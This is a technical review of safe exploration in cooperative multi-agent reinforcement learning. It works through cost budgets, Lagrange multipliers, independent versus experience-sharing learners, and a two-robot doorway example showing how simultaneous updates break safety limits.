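# Safe exploration and constraint violations in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning

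## Cooperative learning with safety limits

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well the action served the task. Over many attempts, the agent shifts towards actions that bring more reward. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act at the same time in the same environment and share one reward. Typical applications include warehouse robots, drone swarms, traffic signals and ride-hailing fleets.

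An agent that learns in this way has to try harmful actions, or come close to them, before it has any evidence that they are harmful. This matters little in a simulator, but on a warehouse floor it means damaged shelves and robots. Safe exploration is the study of how to keep harm within a limit while the agent is still learning. The common approach records harm as a cost, separate from the reward, and sets a limit on that cost. This approach has a large literature for single agents, but *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes the work on teams as a young field with many open problems.

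### The constrained cooperative Markov game

The standard model of a cooperative team is a Markov game. At each step the environment is in some state s, and agent i usually sees only part of it, a local observation oᵢ. *DeCOM* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) writes this as oᵢ = T(s, i), where the function T returns agent i's partial view of the state. Each of the n agents picks an action, and together these form the joint action a. The team then receives the reward r(s, a), and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a.

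A policy is the rule by which an agent acts. It gives a probability for each action, given what the agent observes. Because the agents act separately, the policy of the whole team is a product:

π(a | o) = π₁(a₁ | o₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | oₙ)

The product form restricts the agents to randomising independently, so they cannot use a shared random signal when they act. Some papers relax the other restriction, which is on what the agents see. For example, *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) lets every policy depend on the full state.

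The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, which is one attempt at the task from start to finish. Most papers multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at most 1, so that later rewards count for less. The expected return of a joint policy is then

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Safety adds two objects to the game. Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, define a cost function c(s, a), which is never negative, and a budget d, which is the largest expected cost that the team may incur in an episode. The problem becomes

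maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d, where C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The cost can be any quantity that the designers want to cap. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, the costs include unfairness and operating expense as well as lack of safety. They tested their method in a simulation with 500 agents, built from about a million ride-hailing orders in Chengdu, China.

### Two robots at a doorway

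A very small game can show most of the difficulties. Two robots meet at a doorway that only one can pass through at a time. They have identical observations, and each chooses once between Go and Wait.

| | Robot 2 goes | Robot 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 goes** | reward 0, cost 1 | reward 10, cost 0 |
| **Robot 1 waits** | reward 10, cost 0 | reward 0, cost 0 |

Suppose each robot independently goes with probability p. The probability that exactly one goes is 2p(1 − p), so the expected reward is 20p(1 − p). The probability that both go is p², which is also the expected cost. At p = 0.5, the team earns 5 on average and collides in a quarter of its episodes. If one robot always goes and the other always waits, the team earns 10 and never collides.

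The second arrangement is better for both safety and reward, but two robots that run the same policy cannot reach it. They see the same thing, so the policy gives both the same p, which limits their expected reward to 5. A budget of d = 0.04 limits p to 0.2 and lowers the expected reward to 3.2. With d = 0, both robots wait forever and earn nothing. If one robot goes and the other waits, they satisfy every budget without losing reward, so the trade-off between safety and return in this game comes entirely from the robots' failure to take different roles.

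### Critics, advantages and the price of cost

In practice a policy is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting its weights θ. To know which way to adjust them, the agents need an estimate of how good an action was, including its later effects. Gu and colleagues define two quantities for this. Q(s, a) is the expected return when the team takes joint action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. V(s) is the average of Q over the actions that the policy would pick in s. A critic is a learned estimate of either quantity. It learns by comparing its own prediction with a slightly better-informed one, the reward just received plus the discounted prediction for the next step:

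target for Q(s, a) = r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and a′ the joint action taken there. Yang and colleagues train one critic on rewards in this way, and one further critic on each type of cost.

The difference between the two quantities is the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's own average in that state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The policy gradient is the direction in which to move the weights so that the return rises. For agent i it is, roughly, an average over the steps that the team has experienced:

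∇J ≈ average of [ ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ) × A(s, a) ]

The update makes an action more likely when its advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

This handles the reward alone. The most common way to bring in the budget is a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as a price on cost. After each round of training the algorithm compares the measured cost with the budget and changes the price:

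λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d))

Here η is a step size. The multiplier λ rises when the team's cost is over budget and falls, but never below zero, when the cost is under budget. The policy update then uses the reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage, instead of the reward advantage alone.

In the doorway example, suppose two robots run one common policy under a cost budget of 0.04. For a given Lagrange multiplier λ, they maximise 20p(1 − p) − λp², and the best p is 10/(20 + λ). When λ starts at zero, p is 0.5 and the expected cost is 0.25, about six times the budget. With η = 10, the first update raises λ to 2.1, which lowers p only to 0.45. λ must reach 30 for p to fall to 0.2 and the expected cost to meet the budget. When the partner goes with probability 0.2, Go earns 8 on average against a policy average of 3.2, an advantage of 4.8. Its expected cost is 0.2 against an average of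 0.04, a cost advantage of 0.16. Multiplying this by λ = 30 gives 4.8, which cancels the reward advantage.

A designer could replace the multiplier with a fixed penalty for each collision. In this game the penalty would have to be 30, three times the reward for getting through the door, and that number isn't obvious from the problem statement. Kushwaha and colleagues object to fixed penalties because someone has to tune the weights and because a penalty does not guarantee that the policy respects the limit. The multiplier adjusts to the right value automatically, but only as the team exceeds its budget. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the agents may break the limit during learning if λ is too small, and may learn too slowly if it starts too large.

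### What a limit applies to

The budget above is an average constraint. A team at p = 0.2 with a budget of 0.04 is within its limit, and it still collides in one episode out of 25. For wear, energy use or minor contact that may be acceptable. Other hazards do not average out. A robot arm that exceeds its torque limit once can suffer permanent damage, so a limit of this kind has to hold at every step. This is a state-wise constraint, which Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write in its strictest form as

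P[ c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ξ ] = 1 for every step t

where ξ is the largest cost allowed in a single step. Theirs is one of seven formulations in common use. Another, the chance constraint, caps the probability that the agents enter an unsafe state at any time in the episode. That probability is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps, so a designer who wants a chance constraint can impose an average one and err on the side of caution. The average and state-wise forms also meet at zero. Since cost is never negative, an expected cost of zero leaves no room for any unsafe event.

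*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (2024) points out that some states satisfy a state-wise limit now but allow no joint policy that will keep satisfying it. For example, two robots that approach the doorway too fast to brake have not yet collided, but they will. A method for strict limits therefore has to keep the team out of such states as well as prevent the collisions themselves. Average limits do not pose this difficulty in the same form.

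Limits also differ in whose cost they count. Gu and colleagues use individual constraints, in which each agent has its own cost functions and thresholds, and each cost depends only on the state and that agent's action. The benchmark *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) uses the same form. Such a cost can count a collision only after it happens. At the doorway, Robot 1's cost for choosing Go in a given state is the same whether or not Robot 2 also goes, so the collision cost has to appear in the next state, once the robots are touching. Gu and colleagues argue that this is realistic because an action has immediate effects only nearby and the other agents suffer the consequences later.

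A team constraint limits a cost that the agents cause together. Zheng and colleagues use one shared cost for the whole team, while Yang and colleagues cap the average of the agents' costs, which lets one agent incur a high cost as long as its teammates' costs stay low. Some hazards can only be described naturally with a team constraint. *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) separates local safety properties, which can be checked from a single robot's state, from global ones, which need the joint state. Avoiding a wall is a local property, while keeping two robots apart or keeping a group within radio range of one another is global. Kushwaha and colleagues add that many global costs do not split into a sum of one term per agent, which leaves open how to divide responsibility for a violation.

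### Violations during training and after it

A constraint on the final policy does not limit violations during training. Suppose that two teams both end with one robot that always goes and one that always waits. The first team learned this in 40 episodes at p = 0.5 and collided about 10 times. The second took 4,000 episodes and collided about 1,000 times. The final policies are identical and have zero cost, so only a count of training violations distinguishes the teams. A violation means expected cost above the budget if the budget is positive, or any collision if the limit is zero.

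Safety guarantees are far more common for the finished policy than for the training period. Wachi and colleagues tabulated single-agent methods and marked which have a proof of safety during training. Of the 18 methods that learn by acting in the environment under an average constraint, one has such a proof. Of the eight under the strict state-wise constraint described above, seven do. Kushwaha and colleagues observe that safety during learning typically requires extra assumptions, such as well-behaved dynamics or a safe policy to start from, and researchers who impose a strict limit have generally had to make those assumptions at the outset. The higher proportion of proofs therefore doesn't show that strict limits are easier to respect.

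### Why several learners make exploration harder

With more than one agent, the safety of an action depends on what the other agents do. Gu and colleagues give the example of two cars that cross an unprotected junction, each unaware of the other, where either manoeuvre would be harmless alone. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about two drones, which can each fly safely and still collide or overload the same communication link.

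At the doorway, three of the four joint actions are safe. Separate rules for each robot cannot permit all three and exclude the fourth, because if each robot may go, both may go at once. Safe rules for separate agents must therefore exclude some safe combinations of actions, and *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the best safe joint policy may depend on those combinations. This is a particular problem for shields, components that forbid or replace unsafe actions before the agents carry them out.

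As the other agents learn, their behaviour changes, so the environment shifts from any one agent's point of view. This is called non-stationarity. Let q be the probability that Robot 2 goes. For Robot 1, Go then has an expected reward of 10(1 − q) and an expected cost of q, while Wait has an expected reward of 10q and no cost. If Robot 2 is cautious and q is 0.1, Go has an expected reward of 9 and an expected cost of 0.1. If q rises to 0.9, the same action on the same observation has an expected reward of 1 and an expected cost of 0.9. What Robot 1 learned about the danger of Go is then out of date, even though the doorway has not changed.

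Two cautious learners can exceed a safety limit this way even if both interpret their data correctly. Both start at p = 0.1, where Go earns 9 and Wait earns 1, so both have good reason to go more often. Once each goes half the time, collisions have risen from one episode in a hundred to one in four. Small steps help less than they would for a single agent, because the agents' steps combine. With a budget of 0.04, either robot alone could raise its probability of going from 0.1 to 0.4, and the team would be exactly on budget (0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04). If both do so in the same update, the expected cost is 0.16, four times the limit.

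Local observation makes this worse. A rule that any two drones must keep a minimum distance depends on the positions of both, and, as Kushwaha and colleagues remark, no single agent can evaluate such a global constraint. A central controller could treat the team as a single agent, observing everything and choosing the joint action, and so resolve the doorway case immediately. But the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the size of the team (ten robots with two actions each already have 1,024), and the controller needs a working link to every robot for as long as the team operates.

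Most methods therefore have each agent act on its own observation and differ in what information they use during training. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) classifies algorithms by the information available during training and execution. Independent learners are decentralised at both stages. *Path Planning through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2025) defines them as agents that update their policies using only local observations and rewards, and treat their teammates as part of the environment. Methods that share experience also train each agent on the others' trajectories, so one robot's collision becomes training data for the whole team. Methods with centralised critics keep the policies local but train them with a critic that receives the global state, or all the agents' observations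 or actions. Constrained versions such as MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian use centralised critics for cost as well.

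## The case for independent learners

In the strictest form of independent learning, as *Model-Based Decentralized Policy Optimization* (2023) defines it, the agents neither communicate nor share parameters, during training or afterwards. No machine has to collect the team's data or have access to the global state, so the agents can keep learning after deployment, even without a working link to one another.

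*Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) adds that agents can keep their data private and that the effort of learning does not grow exponentially with the size of the team. For example, ten independent learners with two actions each estimate 20 action values in total, while a central controller has to estimate 1,024, one for each joint action. *EU-ETS under attack?* (2026), a study of carbon pricing in the power sector, notes that total memory also grows only linearly, because each agent's networks stay the same size as the team grows.

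Independent learners can also take on different roles. Suppose that at the doorway, Robot 1 goes with probability 0.6 and Robot 2 with probability 0.4. Robot 1 earns 6 by going and 4 by waiting, while Robot 2 earns 4 by going and 6 by waiting. Each robot therefore becomes more likely to take the action it already favors, until Robot 1 always goes and Robot 2 always waits. Two robots that share a policy cannot develop different roles in this way.

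### Independent Q-learning

In independent Q-learning, each agent i learns a function Qᵢ(oᵢ, aᵢ), its estimate of the return from taking action aᵢ on observation oᵢ. It repeats four steps:

1. The agent picks the action with the highest Qᵢ or, with a small probability, a random one.
2. It stores its observation, action, reward and next observation in its own memory, the replay buffer.
3. It draws a random batch from the buffer and moves each Qᵢ(oᵢ, aᵢ) towards the target r + γ max Qᵢ(oᵢ′, a′), where the maximum is over its own next actions a′.
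4. It computes these targets with an older copy of its network, the target network, and refreshes the copy from time to time so that the targets do not shift at every update.

*Quantum Frog* (2026), a study of a cooperative game for two frogs, gives each frog its own network, buffer, target network and reward. But both frogs see the full state, so only their learning is independent.

The other agents affect the target only through the reward and the next observation. This keeps the method simple, but the replay buffer can hold experience from before a partner's behavior changed. If half of Robot 1's experience of Go dates from when Robot 2 went with probability 0.1, and half from when it went with probability 0.9, the learned value of Go settles at 5. The correct value is 9 at the lower probability and 1 at the higher.

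### Independent PPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a policy directly and discards old experience after each round of updates. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, adapted it to teams as independent PPO, or IPPO. Each agent first acts for a fixed number of steps. Its local critic V(oᵢ) then supplies a prediction error for each step:

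δₜ = rₜ + γ V(oᵢ,ₜ₊₁) − V(oᵢ,ₜ)

Here rₜ is the team's reward, which stands in for the agent's own contribution. The agent estimates its advantage by adding the errors that follow an action, with less weight on later ones:

Aₜ = δₜ + (0.99 × 0.95) δₜ₊₁ + (0.99 × 0.95)² δₜ₊₂ + …

Next comes the policy update. Let ρ be the probability of the chosen action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The agent maximises the average of

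min[ ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ]

where clip holds ρ within the stated range. With ε = 0.2, the value that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues used, a good action adds nothing more to the objective once its probability has risen by 20%, and a bad one adds nothing more once its probability has fallen by 20%. MAPPO, the best-known method with a centralised critic, uses the same update but gives its critic the global state.

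### A local cost critic and a local multiplier

To handle safety, each agent adds a second local critic, trained on costs in the same way, and its own multiplier λᵢ. The policy update weighs reward against cost as before, but uses only the agent's own estimates. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of power-grid tasks, includes this method as a baseline called IPPO-Lagrangian. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents another decentralised variant, in which each agent's policy, reward critic and cost critic take only that agent's observations.

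An agent needs only its own cost and budget to handle an individual constraint. A team constraint is harder because either every agent must receive the team's total cost, which it may not be able to measure with its own sensors, or each agent must get a fixed share of the budget.

### The StarCraft result and what followed

By 2020, most new methods for cooperative tasks relied on a centralised value function. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested IPPO against such methods on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of video-game battles in which each agent controls one unit. On a hard map called *corridor*, IPPO won 80% of its test games after 10 million steps, while MAPPO won none, according to figures from another research group. On two other hard maps, IPPO won 60% and 90% of its games, compared with 9% and 80% for MAPPO. In a follow-up test on six maps, IPPO did poorly on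 all of them without clipping, and lowering the learning rate did not make up for its absence. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggested that clipping suppresses destructive updates when teammates change their behaviour.

Later studies mostly found a smaller gap between IPPO and MAPPO. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) found that IPPO performed slightly worse than MAPPO on two of three small cooperative tasks. Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*, found that the two performed similarly on four SMAC maps. But *A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design* (2026) reported that MAPPO learned faster and achieved higher long-term returns than independent learners in a board game that mixes cooperation and competition.

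The agents in the 2020 result were also less independent than the name IPPO suggests. They all shared one policy network and one critic network, so each benefited from the others' data. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts IPPO as centralised training for this reason, whereas *Coordination Matters* (2026) lists it as decentralised. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* avoids the confusion by calling the version with shared networks IPPO-PS.

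The SMAC maps were a weak test of coordination. *SMACv2* (2022) trained policies that saw only the agent's identity and the time step. These policies did worse overall than those with normal observations, but they still performed well on a range of maps. On such maps, agents can succeed with a memorised sequence of actions and hardly need to react to one another. SMAC scores victories and has no separate safety cost. The StarCraft results are therefore good evidence that local critics can support high returns, but they provide no evidence about constraint violations.

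### When both robots relax at once

The main danger for independent learners is that they relax their caution in the same update, as the two robots did at the doorway. Local multipliers do not prevent this. Suppose the budget is 0.08 and each robot chooses Go with probability 0.1. The team is well under budget, so both multipliers are zero and only the reward counts, which favours Go by 9 to 1. If only one robot moved to 0.8, the expected reward would rise from 1.8 to 7.4, and the expected cost would be 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, exactly the budget.

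Both robots have equivalent data, so both move to 0.8. The collision rate rises from 0.01 to 0.64, eight times the budget, and the expected reward is only 3.2.

The multipliers rise only after the collisions have happened. With a step size of η = 10, one round at 0.8 adds 5.6 to each multiplier. Go now looks far worse than Wait, so suppose both robots fall back to 0.1. The next round is under budget and lowers each multiplier by 0.7. With a partner at 0.1, Go is worth 9 − 0.1λ and Wait is worth 1, so Go stays attractive until the multiplier λ reaches 80. The robots jump to 0.8 and back 17 times before λ is high enough to stop them. It then falls in every round at 0.1, and after five more of these rounds it is below 80 and the robots jump again.

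Real learners would not cycle so regularly, but Jordan and colleagues give a general reason to doubt independent multipliers. In single-agent problems, methods of this kind have convergence guarantees because of strong duality, which means roughly that the best value under the constraint equals the best value achievable by replacing the constraint with a suitably weighted penalty. They cite a proof that strong duality can fail in constrained Markov potential games, a class that includes teams with a common reward. Separate learners may then adjust their multipliers indefinitely with no guarantee of reaching a solution.

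### What smaller policy steps do

If each robot's probability of going rises from p to p + Δ, the new collision rate is (p + Δ)². Each robot, assuming that its partner stays at p, predicts a rate of p(p + Δ), which is too low by Δ(p + Δ). This error is 0.56 for a jump from 0.1 to 0.8, but only 0.0075 for a step from 0.1 to 0.15.

Sun and colleagues prove a corresponding result for returns. They measure a policy's change by its total variation distance, which for a robot with two actions is simply the change in its probability of going. Let α be the sum of these changes over all N agents, averaged over the states that agent k visits. When every agent updates at once, the gain in expected return for agent k's policy is at least

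1/(1 − γ) × [ Σⱼ Uⱼ − 2Nγξα/(1 − γ) ]

Uⱼ is the estimated gain from agent j's update, and ξ is the largest possible size of an advantage. The subtracted term accounts for how the other agents' updates change the environment. It shrinks with α, so if the team's combined change is small enough, its estimated improvements should be real. To keep the sum below a limit δ, each agent may change by at most δ/N, so larger teams need a smaller clipping range.

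Sun and colleagues' experiments on SMAC are consistent with this. At a fixed clipping range of 0.1, the combined change grew almost in proportion to the number of agents. Clipping at 0.5 or more led to early stagnation on maps with many agents, and they prefer values such as 0.08, 0.05 or 0.03 for teams of 10 and 27. But 0.01 made the updates too small to be effective on maps with five and eight agents. Sun and colleagues apply this clipping in centralised training with shared networks. Fully separate agents could choose a clipping range in advance based on the team size, but they couldn't check that the others had done the same.

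Clipping is also only an approximate limit. Sun and colleagues observed probability ratios of up to 1.6 with a clipping range of 0.3. The doorway example shows how a ratio can exceed the range. At ε = 0.2, the episodes in which a robot went stop raising its probability of Go once it reaches 0.12. But the episodes in which it waited, which did badly on average, keep lowering the probability of Wait until it has fallen by a fifth, from 0.9 to 0.72, which raises the probability of Go to 0.28. The table follows both robots until they first exceed the budget of 0.08, assuming each update moves as far as clipping allows.

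| Update | Collision rate in successive rounds | First rate over budget, as a multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Jump to 0.8 | 0.01, 0.64 | 8.0 |
| PPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.01, 0.078, 0.18 | 2.2 |
| PPO, ε = 0.1 | 0.01, 0.036, 0.073, 0.118 | 1.5 |

Smaller steps delay the first violation and make it less severe, but do not prevent it. In every row, the multipliers stay at zero until the team is over budget. The theorem does not guarantee that the team stays within budget either, because it applies to return, not cost.

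Two further methods offer guarantees for separate learners. Su and Lu (2022), in *Decentralized Policy Optimization*, derive an objective that each agent can maximise alone, with a guarantee that the joint policy does not get worse. Their method achieved higher returns than IPPO on most of their tasks. Jordan and colleagues, unlike Su and Lu, include a cost. In each round, their algorithm penalises distance from the current policy in both the objective and the constraint, which discourages large simultaneous policy changes. They prove that it converges to an approximate constrained Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent can gain much by changing its own behaviour while staying within the cost budget. The method requires all agents to observe the same state and receive the same cost.

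This kind of equilibrium can still be poor for the team. With a budget of 0.08, both robots can settle on going with probability 0.283. Neither can go more often without exceeding the budget, and neither gains by going less often. They earn about 4.1, but could earn 10 without using any of the budget if they took different roles.

### A fully decentralised method for monitoring networks

In *Fully Decentralized and Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Control on Networks*, Rogalski and Welikala (2026) tested independent learners on a task that agents can do fairly well using local decisions. Four agents move around a network of 50, 100 or 200 nodes and monitor target nodes. The uncertainty at a target rises by one for each step without an agent and falls by one for each step with an agent present. The agents share no data or parameters, even in training.

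Each agent sees its own node and the adjacent ones, and keeps a map of what it last saw elsewhere. One neural network processes the structure of this map, and another estimates the current uncertainty at every node. Their outputs go to a policy and a local critic. A filter removes any move to a node whose estimated uncertainty is below 90% of the highest estimate in the network. If the filter removes every move, the agent moves to the reachable node with the highest estimate. The agent stays at each node for ten steps.

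Rogalski and Welikala's separate learners had an average uncertainty of 1,736.3, 26.3% below the 2,356.7 of a centralised policy with a shared map and shared networks. Without the filter, their average uncertainty rose to 3,006, the same as for random movement. But the centralised policy was run with only one random seed, against three for the separate learners, and results varied widely between runs. The comparison shows that fully separate learners can do well on this task, but it is too limited to establish that they do better than a centralised team.

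Safety in this study means that agents do not neglect targets. By that measure the centralised policy did much better: the longest gap between visits averaged 322 steps, against 1,176.6 for the decentralised agents. Rogalski and Welikala suggest that these agents concentrate on a small area. No target can exceed their formal safety limit, because the highest permitted uncertainty equals the number of time steps, and a target's uncertainty starts at zero and rises by at most one unit per step. The filter ranks nodes by estimated uncertainty and does not enforce a budget. The study therefore shows that a filter on local estimates can direct separate agents to useful places, but it does not measure collisions or any other harm during learning.

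### Methods that let neighbours communicate

Several other methods are called "decentralised" or "distributed" although their agents exchange information. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) studies buildings that draw power from one grid under a limit on their total average consumption. The policies are trained separately and take as an extra input a multiplier, which sets the penalty on consumption, so they can respond to any penalty. In operation, each building compares its own consumption with an equal share of the limit, adjusts its multiplier, and then averages it with its neighbours' multipliers.

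Averaging the multipliers matters when agents' needs differ. Suppose two buildings share a limit of 10 units, and one needs 8 while the other needs 2. Together they meet the limit, but the first is 3 units over its equal share of 5, so its multiplier keeps rising, while the second is 3 units under, so its multiplier falls to zero. If they average their multipliers, the excess and the shortfall cancel and the multipliers can settle.

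Amaya-Corredor and colleagues observed this failure with a grid limit of 27% of peak demand. Without averaging, the multipliers of the two buildings with the highest demand rose to their maximum. Together, the buildings stayed under the grid limit, but only by postponing part of their demand indefinitely. Judged by violations alone, this behaviour would have seemed safe. With averaging, the buildings met both the limit and their demand, at a cost within 0.2% of a centralised solution, and the method scaled to 1,000 agents. Fixed multipliers worked poorly in comparison, as only seven of the 414 combinations the researchers tried with IPPO gave acceptable behaviour.

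This method assumes separable dynamics, meaning one agent's actions never affect another agent's state. That assumption is reasonable for buildings on a grid, but Amaya-Corredor and colleagues note that it excludes much multi-robot coordination. Averaging also would not help at the doorway, because both robots record the same collisions and their multipliers are already equal.

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies*, allow agents to affect their neighbours' states and give each agent its own constraint, but their agents need far more information, including nearby agents' states and estimates of their policy parameters. The algorithm is guaranteed to converge to an approximate stationary point, where small changes bring little improvement, but not to the best safe policy. Zhang, Wang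 and colleagues (2021), in *MARL with General Utilities via Decentralized Shadow Reward Actor-Critic*, go further and let every agent see the global state and all actions.

| Method | What an agent observes | What agents exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Rogalski and Welikala | Its own node and adjacent nodes | Nothing |
| Jordan and colleagues | The shared state, its own action and reward, the common cost | Nothing |
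| Amaya-Corredor and colleagues | Its own state | Multipliers, with neighbours |
| Dai and colleagues | The states of nearby agents | Policy parameters and multipliers, with neighbours |
| Zhang and colleagues | The global state and all actions | Critic parameters, with neighbours |

More communication may not always improve safety. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) trained several agents to control the joints of each simulated robot while exchanging messages, then tested them without messages. The reward fell from 2,527 to 982 on one robot but did not fall on another. Removing the messages had no consistent effect on cost across the tasks.

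Very little coordination is needed at the doorway. Jordan and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm in which agents take turns updating while the others hold their policies fixed. If only Robot 1 moves from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected cost is 0.08, exactly on budget. On Robot 2's turn, Go earns 2 and Wait earns 8, so it learns to wait. Robot 1 can then go every time, and the team earns 10 without ever exceeding its budget. But the robots have to agree on whose turn it is, which fully independent learners cannot do.

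## The case for sharing experience among agents

Sharing experience could make training safer because agents can learn from each other's mistakes. Suppose ten warehouse robots learn independently to avoid a shelf that sticks out into the aisle. If each must hit the shelf five times before its policy avoids it, the fleet hits it 50 times. If every robot also trained on its teammates' experience, five collisions in total might be enough. During training, sharing requires a communication link or a central machine that stores every agent's trajectories, which are records of its observations, actions and rewards.

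Methods for sharing experience were developed mainly to speed up learning. When rewards are sparse, an agent may explore for a long time before it earns any, so one agent's success is valuable data for the whole team.

### Shared Experience Actor-Critic

Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020), in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a method called SEAC, which stays close to independent learning. Each agent keeps its own policy network and its own critic. The difference is in the update, where agent i uses its teammates' steps as well as its own. For a step that agent k took, agent i computes the prediction error

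δᵢₖ = rₖ + γ Vᵢ(oₖ′) − Vᵢ(oₖ)

The error uses agent k's reward and observations but agent i's critic, Vᵢ, so it estimates how much better agent k's step turned out than agent i's critic predicted.

Agent k chose the action with its own probabilities, which differ from agent i's. SEAC corrects for this with an importance weight:

wᵢₖ = πᵢ(aₖ | oₖ) / πₖ(aₖ | oₖ)

If agent i takes an action three times as often as agent k does, each of k's steps with that action counts three times. Agent i then adjusts its policy to lower the actor loss, and its critic to lower the critic loss:

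actor loss = − log πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ) δᵢᵢ − β Σₖ wᵢₖ log πᵢ(aₖ | oₖ) δᵢₖ

critic loss = δᵢᵢ² + β Σₖ wᵢₖ δᵢₖ²

The sums run over all teammates k, and δᵢᵢ is the error on agent i's own step. The first term of each loss is the same as for an independent learner. The second term makes an action more likely if it went well for a teammate, even if agent i has never tried it. The factor β sets how much the teammates' data count, and at β = 0 the agents learn independently. Christianos and colleagues used β = 1 and found similar performance across a wide range of values.

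The method assumes that all agents have the same observation and action spaces, since otherwise agent i's networks could not process agent k's steps. During training, each agent also needs access to the others' observations, actions and rewards, and to the probabilities their policies assigned to those actions. The gradients from one agent's experience must be useful to the others, but the agents do not need identical reward functions.

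### Returns on sparse-reward tasks

Christianos and colleagues tested SEAC on ten tasks from four environments, with five random seeds each. In the first, three predators earn a reward only when at least two of them reach the prey together. In the second, a StarCraft team receives its only reward at the end of a battle. In the third, agents collect food that may take several of them to lift. In the fourth, warehouse robots earn a reward for each requested shelf they deliver, but they see only the nine cells around them.

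The main baselines were independent actor-critic, which is SEAC without the shared terms, and shared-network actor-critic, which trains one policy on every agent's data. SEAC needed up to 70% fewer training steps. On the hardest warehouse task, its final return was about 70% above that of the independent learners and about 160% above that of the shared network. In a warehouse of 10 by 20 cells, four SEAC robots made about 24 deliveries per episode, compared with 14 for independent robots and 10 for robots with a shared network. MADDPG and QMIX, two established methods with centralised training, made no deliveries there, although each matched SEAC on one task elsewhere. On the easiest food-collection task, SEAC and the two main baselines performed about equally, and in StarCraft the SEAC agents learned to run away rather than to win.

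Christianos and colleagues think sharing experience helps because the agents improve at similar rates. When agents learn independently, a robot that masters deliveries early takes most of them, leaving its teammates few chances to learn from a success.

Christianos and colleagues measured returns in these experiments, and did not test a cost budget or count collisions. Faster learning could still reduce violations during training because the agents would take fewer steps. With 70% fewer steps, total violations would rise only if the rate per step more than tripled. Whether the rate stays below that level depends on what the agents learn from one another's violations.

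### When one robot's accident misleads another

A shelf that sticks out is equally dangerous to every robot, whatever the others do, but whether two robots collide depends on both their actions. A collision cost therefore violates an assumption that Christianos and colleagues make in deriving the losses. They assume that an agent's reward depends only on its own action, which removes the partner's action from the formula.

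The doorway game illustrates how large the error could be if SEAC's weighting were applied to costs, which Christianos and colleagues did not do. Suppose robot i goes with probability 0.9 and robot k with probability 0.1. When i goes, it collides 10% of the time, because k rarely goes. When k goes, it collides 90% of the time. Robot i estimates its own collision rate from 100 typical episodes, using both robots' records. The importance weight on k's Go action is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9.

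| Record | Times the robot went | Collisions | Weight | Weighted times | Weighted collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot i's own | 90 | 9 | 1 | 90 | 9 |
| Robot k's | 10 | 9 | 9 | 90 | 81 |
| Both | 100 | 18 | | 180 | 90 |

The estimate of robot i's collision rate from the pooled data is 90 / 180 = 0.5, five times the true rate of 0.1. The weight corrects for how rarely robot k goes, but not for k's different partner. Robot k meets i, which nearly always goes, while i meets k, which rarely does. The estimate would be 0.18 without the weights, so the correction makes the estimate worse in this case.

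Robot k's error is more dangerous because k underestimates its collision rate for Go by almost half. Its true rate is 0.9, and its own ten attempts include nine collisions. Its weight of 1/9 on i's data adds ten weighted attempts with one collision, so its estimate is also 0.5.

Sharing has the same effect on rewards. With β = 1, both robots learn from the same averages. Independent robots that start at probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 settle into different roles. When the robots share, Go and Wait each earn an average of 5 for both, so neither has a reason to specialise. A smaller β would restore part of the difference.

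A full correction would also weight each step by how likely the partner's action was. For the nine episodes in which both robots went, the two corrections cancel and the weight is 1. For the single episode in which k went and i waited, the weight is 9 × 9 = 81. This gives the correct rate of 9 collisions in 90 weighted attempts, but one episode accounts for 90% of the total weight, so with real data the estimate would be extremely noisy. The correction also requires every agent's actions, which centralised critics can use directly.

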